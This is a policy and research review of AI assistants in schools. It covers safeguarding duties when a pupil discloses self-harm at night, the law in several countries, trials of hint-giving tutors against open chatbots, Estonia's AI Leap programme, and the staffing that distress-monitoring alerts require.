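| Who | What they should do | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Train the model to recognise self-harm and respond safely | It doesn't know who the girl is and has no contract with the school |
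| Product supplier | Detect the disclosure, direct her to human help and alert the DSL | The detector misses it, or the alert goes to an old address |
| School | Choose and check the product, keep contact details current and decide who receives alerts at night | Nobody reads the alert until morning |
| Teacher | Act immediately on any concern they become aware of | They are asleep, or assume the DSL has dealt with it |

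The product has to detect the disclosure because no staff are watching. Some of the product standards depend on the underlying model, but the department makes the supplier that deals with the school responsible for meeting them. When the developer releases a new version of the model, the supplier should test whether it is worse at recognising self-harm before pupils use it.

The supplier should have asked for the designated safeguarding lead's contact details at set-up and confirmed them before switching the product on. It should then send high-risk alerts "within an agreed timescale". The department doesn't set that timescale, so a school could agree to five minutes or to the next working day. The filtering and monitoring guidance is stricter about reporting and calls for an immediate report of high-risk incidents, though staff may not read the report right away.

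Under the safeguarding guidance, a designated safeguarding lead (DSL) or deputy should always be available during school hours in term time, but nobody is required to be reading that inbox at 10 pm. *KCSiE 2026* (Durbridge, 2026), an article by a lawyer who advises schools, confirms that there is no requirement outside school hours, except that a school would be expected to arrange cover for out-of-hours activities. The guidance doesn't specify whether a homework assistant counts as an out-of-hours activity. The term probably refers to clubs and trips, but a school that sets homework on a product and leaves it running at night has also chosen to offer pupils a service at that hour. The department lists night-time use as a possible sign of distress but doesn't say who should respond to it at night.

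If nobody is on duty, the assistant's reply may be the only response the girl gets before morning. Telling her to speak to a teacher won't help at 10 pm. The reply should point her to help available at that hour, such as Childline, encourage her to tell an adult at home if that is safe, and tell her to call 999 if she is in immediate danger. It shouldn't imply that someone at school has read her message.

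A teacher who sees the alert that evening shouldn't wait for the DSL. Under the guidance, staff who think a child is in danger should call 999 or have a parent or other suitable adult take the child to A&E. In less urgent cases, they can contact a senior leader or the council's children's social care service. Enfield Council's *Model Child Protection Policy 2026* (2026), for example, lists a separate number for urgent help at night, at weekends and on bank holidays. The teacher should tell the DSL as soon as possible afterwards.

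If the alert waits until morning, the DSL should follow it up at once and decide whether the girl needs support from the school, a wider assessment or a referral to social care, and consider whether to inform her parents. ChatGPT for Teens can alert linked parents directly, which is faster at night but could put a child at risk if a parent is causing the distress. Under the English standards, alerts go to the school, which may know enough about the family to avoid alerting such a parent but is closed for most of the week.

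A school can't pass all of this responsibility to the supplier. The department said in its consultation response that safeguarding responsibility "cannot be transferred", even when a third party employs the people working with pupils. It was discussing staff, but the same reasoning should apply to an AI assistant. If the alert never arrived, the school might have a claim against the supplier for breach of contract, but it would still have to show that it had chosen the product carefully and checked that alerts worked.

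The obvious solution is to have someone on call, but false alarms could make this hard to sustain. Suppose pupils have 10,000 conversations with the assistant in a month, 10 of which contain a real disclosure. The product detects 9 of those and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest:

9 + (0.5% × 9,990) ≈ 59 alerts

If a third of the alerts come at night, someone has to deal with about 20 a month, of which only 3 are genuine. One designated safeguarding lead could not do that for long, but a group of schools could share a rota. Durbridge describes trusts that already use a duty calendar to cover the holidays.

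A school that can't arrange for staff to read alerts at night could switch the assistant off at, say, 9 pm. This avoids inviting disclosures nobody will read, but pupils who do homework late lose help, and a distressed pupil may turn to a personal chatbot instead. If the school leaves the assistant on, it should tell pupils and parents plainly when staff read alerts. Before giving pupils access, it should also send a test disclosure at 10 pm to see what the assistant writes and who receives the alert.

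### The United States, the European Union and Australia

US federal law for schools deals mainly with pupils' data. The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) applies to schools that receive federal education funding and generally requires a parent's consent before a school shares a pupil's records. A school can still share them with a company that does work its own staff would otherwise do, if the school directly controls how the company uses them. FERPA also lets a school share information in a health or safety emergency, so it would not stop an American school from acting on the girl's message, but it doesn't require anyone to look for such messages.

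COPPA adds duties for companies that collect data from children under 13. The Federal Trade Commission amended the COPPA rule in 2025 and gave most companies until April 2026 to comply. The amended rule bars companies from keeping children's data indefinitely and requires separate parental consent for some sharing with third parties. The commission has long let schools consent on parents' behalf when a company uses the data only for education. It proposed writing this into the rule but left it out of the final version, so schools still rely on the older guidance. A company could comply with both privacy laws and still sell an assistant that responds badly to a child in crisis.

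The EU's AI Act regulates AI in schools according to what the system does. A system is high-risk if it decides admissions, evaluates learning outcomes, assesses what level of education someone should receive or monitors cheating in tests. An assistant that grades homework probably falls into these categories, but one that explains fractions may not. Duties for high-risk systems include human oversight. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them for education until as late as December 2027.

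Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned the use of AI in schools to infer emotions from biometric data such as faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban doesn't cover software that looks for distress only in what a pupil types. An assistant that also judged a pupil's mood through the webcam could violate the ban, so suppliers can't assume that every way of detecting distress is legal in the EU.

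In 2023, Australia's education ministers agreed on a national framework of broad principles for generative AI in schools. Under it, teachers and school leaders remain accountable for decisions they make with the help of AI. This rule is easy to apply when a teacher uses a chatbot to plan a lesson. It is less help to a school in the 10 pm case, where no teacher makes a decision until someone reads the alert.

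### Which products pupils may use

A company can offer a product to schools without letting pupils use it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Teachers* describes a version that is free until June 2028 for verified staff at US schools and is "not for students". Staff can use it with pupils' data under a privacy agreement, and OpenAI doesn't train its models on that data by default. The school still has to keep pupils out. OpenAI advises administrators to exclude student accounts when they connect the staff directory, and to check that unauthorized users can't get in another way.

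In 2025 Google opened Gemini to pupils of all ages with school accounts, if an administrator turns it on, and Microsoft opened Copilot Chat to pupils aged 13 and over. In Google's education accounts, primary and secondary pupils get the under-18 settings unless an administrator marks them as adults. This protective default doesn't rely on guessing anyone's age, but an administrator who wrongly marked a whole year group as adults would remove it for all of them.

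A product's age rules can also depend on who developed its model. Anthropic doesn't let under-18s open a Claude account, but pupils may still use Claude through another company's product. Skill Struck lets pupils of any age use its school chatbot, according to its July 2025 help page *Does a student have to be a certain age to use Chat*. It requires a parent's signature if the school runs the chatbot on ChatGPT, but not if the school runs it on Claude. A school should ask which model a product uses, what that model's developer allows, and whether the supplier will tell the school when it changes models.

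Consumer chatbot laws don't give schools a general exemption. New York's exception for narrow tools would probably apply to a tutor that only discusses maths, but not to a general-purpose assistant. California's definition depends on what a chatbot can do, not on who pays for it. The UK's Online Safety Act exempts some services that schools themselves provide for education, but a commercial supplier can't assume that its product qualifies just because schools buy it.

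## What classroom evidence says about restricted AI tools

A school can buy an assistant that gives hints instead of answers and alerts staff when a pupil seems distressed. Researchers have tested hint-giving tutors in several randomised trials. There is much less evidence on distress alerts, and most of it comes from software that scans pupils' schoolwork, not from AI assistants.

### Hints or answers

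Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known trial, published in a journal in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, it took place in autumn 2023 at a large high school in Turkey, with nearly 1,000 pupils in grades 9 to 11 and four 90-minute maths sessions. Some classes practised with GPT-4 through an ordinary chat window, others used a tutor version instructed to give teacher-designed hints and withhold the solution, and the control classes practised without AI. All the pupils then sat an exam without AI.

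| Group | Practice grades, compared with the control group | Exam without AI, compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Open chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower (−0.19 standard deviations) |
| Hint-giving tutor | 127% higher | About the same (−0.01 standard deviations) |

The figures in standard deviations, a measure of how widely pupils' scores vary, come from *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026). A loss of 0.19 standard deviations would move a pupil from the middle of the control group to about the 42nd percentile.

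Pupils with the tutor earned practice grades more than twice as high as the control group's but did no better in the exam. The hints seem to have prevented a loss without adding any measurable learning. A school that judged the tutor by practice grades or by asking the pupils would have been badly misled. Pupils who used AI overestimated how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

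The open chatbot's exam loss is less certain than the headlines suggest. Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026), in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, reanalysed the data and found that the loss depends on how researchers allow for the small number of classrooms, 44 in all. Pupils in one class share a teacher, so their results aren't independent:

effective number of pupils = number of pupils ÷ (1 + (class size − 1) × similarity within a class)

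Contractor and Reyes count 839 pupils in the trial, or about 19 per class. If we assume a correlation of 0.2 between classmates' results, the sample would provide only as much information as about 180 independent pupils.

GPT-4 is also several generations old. A newer model makes fewer mistakes in maths and should be better at giving only hints, but it can do more of a pupil's homework. The trial can't show which of these differences matters more.

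Other experiments support the distinction between helping learners and giving them answers. Contractor and Reyes found six trials that randomly steered learners towards different uses of the same AI tool. In four, including the Turkish trial, steering learners towards doing their own thinking raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. In one of the other two, a purpose-built programming tutor did no better than ordinary ChatGPT. In the other, written advice on using the tool well didn't raise exam scores, though pupils can ignore advice more easily than a tutor that withholds the answer.

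Contractor and Reyes also cite a study of Chinese secondary pupils in which AI users lost marks in exams. The loss was mainly among those who finished their homework fastest, while AI users who took as long as their classmates scored the same as them. Pupils who rush may differ in other ways, but schools can easily monitor homework time.

### Trials of newer tools

Most school trials since then have used AI alongside a teacher or human tutor. Ghahramani (2026), in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, reports Google's trial of Guided Learning, a Gemini mode that asks questions before it explains. Google also ran a trial with Eedi, a maths platform, reported in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025). *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports a trial of Medly, an AI science tutor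 for GCSEs, the exams that pupils in England take at about 16. Contractor and Reyes summarise a fourth trial, from Nigeria.

| Trial | Pupils | Comparison | Result in favour of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone, maths | 1,763, in grades 7 and 8 | Teacher-led lessons with Gemini, or usual lessons | +0.26 standard deviations |
| Nigeria, English | 759, secondary | Teacher-guided after-school sessions with Microsoft Copilot, or no AI | +0.24 in English skills, +0.21 in the school's own exam |
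| GCSE science | 929 at the start, 644 at the end | Medly, or usual revision | +0.33 standard deviations |
| UK, maths | 165, in five secondary schools | Google's LearnLM with human tutors, or human tutors alone | 66.2% solved new problems on later topics, against 60.7% |

The trial in Sierra Leone is the most informative for schools. For eight weeks, teachers used Gemini in about half of their maths lessons. They set the objectives, led discussions and moved round the room while pupils worked in pairs. Gemini rarely gave a direct solution, and the share of pupils' questions that asked for one fell from 25% in the first week to 10% in the last. On a test of what they could do without AI, these pupils showed that they had learned more than pupils in ordinary lessons. The Turkish tutor had not produced such a gain.

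The teachers may deserve much of the credit, because the trial compared a package of computers, lesson plans and AI with usual teaching. Google developed the product and helped to run the trial. About 19% of enrolled pupils are missing from the analysis. Ghahramani equates the gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress, which implies that these pupils normally gain only 0.15 to 0.22 standard deviations a year. A school where pupils usually progress faster shouldn't expect a gain of that many years. Pupils who were already good at maths gained the most, so a higher average could leave the weakest pupils further behind.

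The GCSE result is larger but less reliable. Almost a third of the pupils never took the final test, and the dropout rate was higher in the control group (33.2%) than in the Medly group (27.7%). The comparison overstates Medly's benefit if keen pupils in the control group were more likely to drop out, and understates it if struggling pupils were. The UK maths trial was small, and its comparison with human tutoring provides little evidence about pupils working alone with an AI.

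Newer models can teach adults. In *StudentBench* (2026), AI tutors with fairly simple prompts produced learning gains equivalent to human tutors' (within a quarter of a standard deviation) on the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate courses. But a 13-year-old with homework due tomorrow has much more reason to trick the tutor into doing the work than a motivated adult preparing for the GRE.

The pooled studies show a positive average effect, but its size depends on which studies are included. Contractor and Reyes find an effect of 0.19 standard deviations across 14 randomised trials in which students took tests without AI, though only five of the trials involved school pupils. In *LLAMA LIMA*, Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues (2026) find an effect of 0.52 across 37 studies of maths learning, but they also include non-randomised studies. The lower figure is safer to plan with. Strohmaier and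 colleagues update their analysis every two months, partly because in April 2026 a journal retracted one of the most cited analyses of ChatGPT and learning.

The most useful finding for schools from these studies is that AI had larger effects when it added to a teacher's instruction than when it replaced it. Effects were also larger in group, teacher-led or tutoring settings than when pupils worked individually. The studies weren't designed to compare these settings, but the pattern fits the results from Nigeria and Sierra Leone.

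### Estonia's national programme

Estonia is trying a restricted AI tutor nationwide. In its first year, the AI Leap programme included all 154 upper secondary schools, with about 20,000 pupils in grades 10 and 11 and 4,900 teachers, according to Apolitical's *AI Leap*. OpenAI and researchers at the University of Tartu built the pupils' app on ChatGPT. A pupil who requests an essay on Greek gods first gets questions about what the essay is for. The team tests the app against 19 criteria from educational psychologists, such as whether it prompts pupils to catch their own mistakes. The app can also recognise warning signs in a conversation and direct the pupil to Estonian support services.

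Teachers got ChatGPT and Gemini accounts and training from August 2025, but pupils had to wait until late January 2026, after a change in the law. By March, 7,700 pupils had activated an account, and just under half of them (about 3,800, or 19% of eligible pupils) used it each week. The programme isn't trying to maximise use, and two months is a short time, but the tutor can't protect most eligible pupils if four in five don't use it in a given week.

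*Tehisaru* (2026), an article in Estonia's teachers' newspaper, Õpetajate Leht, reports on an AI Leap intern's interviews with 22 pupils and 11 teachers at five schools. At some schools, people couldn't create an account or change its settings. Pupils liked the app's explanations. The app didn't give them answers, which made some of them think and annoyed others.

Nobody yet knows whether the app helps pupils learn. The University of Tartu is running a randomised trial with Stanford University and OpenAI, and results are due by the end of 2026. The trial will combine chat records with standardised tests and track motivation and persistence, so it could show much more than counts of active users. Because OpenAI and Tartu researchers also built the app, other researchers should be able to check the data.

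A separate team at Tartu's Centre for Ethics identified 12 risks, which AI Leap summarises. One is that schools may have too little control over the app to meet their legal obligations. The team also warns that pupils may come to treat the AI as human and withdraw from other people.

Estonia has been more careful with younger children. The programme expanded to vocational and basic schools in September 2026, but in basic schools it is training teachers first and pupils still can't use the app, according to Õpetajate Leht's *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi* (2026). AI Leap's chief operations officer told an Irish parliamentary committee that the programme was waiting for an impact study before approaching primary pupils (Irish Examiner's *Oireachtas committee hears how Estonian schools use AI app*).

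### Software that looks for distress

American schools have used software for years to search pupils' writing for signs of suicide or violence. About 1,500 school districts use one such product, Gaggle, according to Newsday. When its AI flags a document or message, a human reviewer at the company looks at it, and the school gets an alert if the reviewer thinks it is serious.

In Polk County, Florida, a district of more than 100,000 pupils, Gaggle produced nearly 500 alerts over four years. WUWF's *Students have been called to the office — and even arrested* (2025) reports that these led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations under a state law on mental-health emergencies. That is about one alert in seven, but this ratio doesn't measure accuracy, because some of the other alerts may have led to gentler help and some of the hospitalised pupils may not have been in danger.

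Vancouver, in Washington state, had far more alerts. Gaggle flagged over 1,000 documents there for suicide and nearly 800 for threats of violence, according to *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*, an investigation by the Associated Press and *The Seattle Times* reprinted by Value the Markets. Many alerts were serious, but many others were false alarms, including an essay on the importance of consent and a short story whose 10th-grade author was called to the principal's office. Neither district's figures show how many pupils in danger the software missed, so nobody can calculate the share it catches.

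Human reviewers reduce the number of false alarms that reach a school. Gaggle, which sells this service, says its reviewers pass on less than 3% of what its AI flags. A school that receives 30 alerts would therefore have had at least 1,000 pieces of pupils' writing flagged, and strangers may have read all of them. During the same investigation, the Vancouver district accidentally gave reporters almost 3,500 sensitive, unredacted pupil documents. Anyone with a link could open them without a password. Gaggle said emergency contacts need to read alerts quickly, often at night on their phones, and it now requires a login after 72 hours.

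The response to an alert may matter more than the software. Research by the think tank RAND, cited by the digital-rights group EFF, found that schools short of mental-health staff often refer alerts to the police. A lawyer quoted in an Associated Press story on MarketBeat says many children remember an involuntary examination as traumatic and damaging.

These accounts suggest that monitoring could make pupils less willing to ask for help, but there is no good direct evidence either way. Some pupils may type a worry into a school assistant because they hope an adult will notice, while others may stop once they hear that a classmate ended up in hospital. The question is worth studying properly because young people do take these worries to chatbots. Pote cites research in which about one in eight 12- to 21-year-olds used them for mental-health advice. Researchers could ask pupils, before and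 after their schools switch on monitoring, whether they would tell a teacher, a friend or a chatbot if they felt suicidal. Similar schools that start monitoring later could serve as the comparison group.

### How many staff an alert system needs

Imagine a school of 1,000 pupils in which 10 are at serious risk during a 12-week term. Its detector catches 80% of those 10 and wrongly flags 2% of the other 990:

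true alerts: 80% × 10 = 8

false alerts: 2% × 990 ≈ 20

Only 8 of the 28 alerts (29%) concern a pupil at serious risk, even though the detector is right about 98% of the time. False alerts outnumber true ones because so few pupils are in danger. The detector also misses two of the ten pupils at serious risk, so staff can't assume that a pupil without alerts is safe. An 80% detection rate may be optimistic, given how often chatbots missed indirect signs of suicide risk in SAFE-Teen.

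Suppose a trained member of staff needs one hour to rule out a false alert, including a talk with the pupil, and six hours to arrange help for a pupil in danger:

(20 × 1) + (8 × 6) = 68 hours

That is almost six hours a week. The work is urgent, so the person doing it can't leave it until Friday afternoon or teach a full timetable, and needs a trained deputy. If the 2% were a weekly rate rather than a rate for the term, there would be about 240 false alerts, and the total would rise to 288 hours, or 24 hours a week, which is most of a full-time job. A school should ask a supplier which period its error rate covers before signing anything.

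The school could make the detector less sensitive. If it then caught 60% of the pupils at risk and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the others, it would produce 6 true alerts and 5 false ones, but it would miss 4 pupils at risk instead of 2. A school that can't handle 28 alerts needs more staff or outside reviewers, and shouldn't reduce the number of alerts by missing more children.

### Do restricted tools send pupils to personal accounts?

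Pupils were using AI long before schools offered it. In Estonia, 90% of upper secondary pupils had used it for learning by early 2024, according to Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru ajastul ei tohi ükski õpetaja jääda üksi* (2026). Most used free versions of commercial apps to finish schoolwork faster, according to AI Leap, quoted in Expertisenetwerk Bèta Onderwijs' *AI Leap Estland* (2025). Schools are therefore asking these pupils to switch from a tool that writes their essays to one that prompts them to think about what an essay is for.

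The low weekly use of Estonia's app and the complaints about withheld answers are consistent with pupils preferring their own accounts, but don't prove it. Some pupils may not have heard of the app or may not have needed it that week, and the figures on commercial tools predate the app. To measure displacement, a school would have to survey pupils anonymously before and after introducing a restricted tutor, asking which tool and account they used for their last few pieces of homework and why.

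Displacement also limits what schools can learn from classroom trials, where pupils mostly use the tool they are given. Suppose the Turkish results applied to homework, and half the pupils with the hint-giving tutor used an open chatbot at home instead:

(50% × −0.01) + (50% × −0.19) = −0.10

If half the pupils left a restricted tutor for an open chatbot, the pupils as a group would lose about half as much learning as if the school had given everyone the open chatbot, even if the tutor worked perfectly. A stricter tutor would do no good if it made the other half leave too. Schools might keep more pupils using the tutor by letting it give a full solution after a real attempt. They can also protect learning by setting some graded work in class without AI.

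### What schools should do at each age

No trial has compared the same tool across age groups, so any age limit is partly a judgment. For children under about 11, the sensible choice is teacher-led use, where the teacher types and the class discusses the reply. Strohmaier and colleagues found moderate evidence of larger effects in primary schools, but this doesn't show that a 7-year-old should have a private conversation with a chatbot. Teacher-led use without individual accounts also avoids the risk that staff miss something a child tells the chatbot privately.

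Pupils aged about 11 to 15 can also use a restricted tutor, at first in lessons and supervised homework clubs. The pupils in Sierra Leone were in or near the lower half of this age range, and they had a teacher in the room. From about 16, pupils can reasonably take the tutor home, as pupils in Estonia do. Open chat is best kept for this older group and for set tasks, such as finding the errors in an essay the chatbot has written.

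Some evidence supports allowing some open chat. In Contractor and Reyes's own experiment, 211 undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic for up to 35 minutes. Those allowed to use AI scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on a test immediately afterwards and 0.21 higher a week later, although the later result could be due to chance. Students who mainly asked for explanations kept most of their advantage, while the few who had the AI write their essay did not. A 16-year-old may be less disciplined than an undergraduate who knows a test is coming in half an hour, so teachers should require pupils to explain their work aloud.

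| Use | Best evidence | Minimum safeguards | What to track | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher-led, any age | Gains in Sierra Leone and Nigeria | Teacher sets the task, checks replies and sees the screens | Scores without AI, with separate figures for weaker pupils | Weaker pupils learn less than in similar classes without AI |
| Restricted tutor, from about 11 | No exam loss in Turkey; a gain in GCSE science, with many pupils missing | Hints before answers, school accounts, tested alerts and trained staff to read them | Scores without AI, personal account use, true and false alerts, known missed cases | Scores fall below those of similar classes, or a test disclosure produces no alert |
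| Open chat, from about 16 | Probable exam loss in Turkey; gains among undergraduates | The restricted tutor's safeguards for distress, set tasks, and pupils' own attempt first | Homework time, scores without AI, ability to explain the work | Homework marks rise while scores without AI fall behind |

A single school will struggle to apply the learning criteria alone. With 30 pupils in an AI class and 30 in a comparison class, a difference of less than about half a standard deviation could easily be chance:

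1.96 × √(1/30 + 1/30) ≈ 0.5

The loss associated with the open chatbot in Turkey was less than half that size. To reliably detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, researchers would need about 400 pupils in each group, and more to account for pupils sharing classes. Groups of schools should therefore agree on one test, randomly choose which classes start first, and pool the results. They should also decide in advance how large a loss would end the trial, because a school that has paid for a three-year licence will be tempted to explain away a bad result.

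A school doesn't need a large sample to act on a safety failure. If a staff member types a clear disclosure of self-harm into a pupil test account and nobody receives an alert, the school should switch off unsupervised use that day and keep it off until the alert works in repeated tests. Teacher-led lessons can continue in the meantime.
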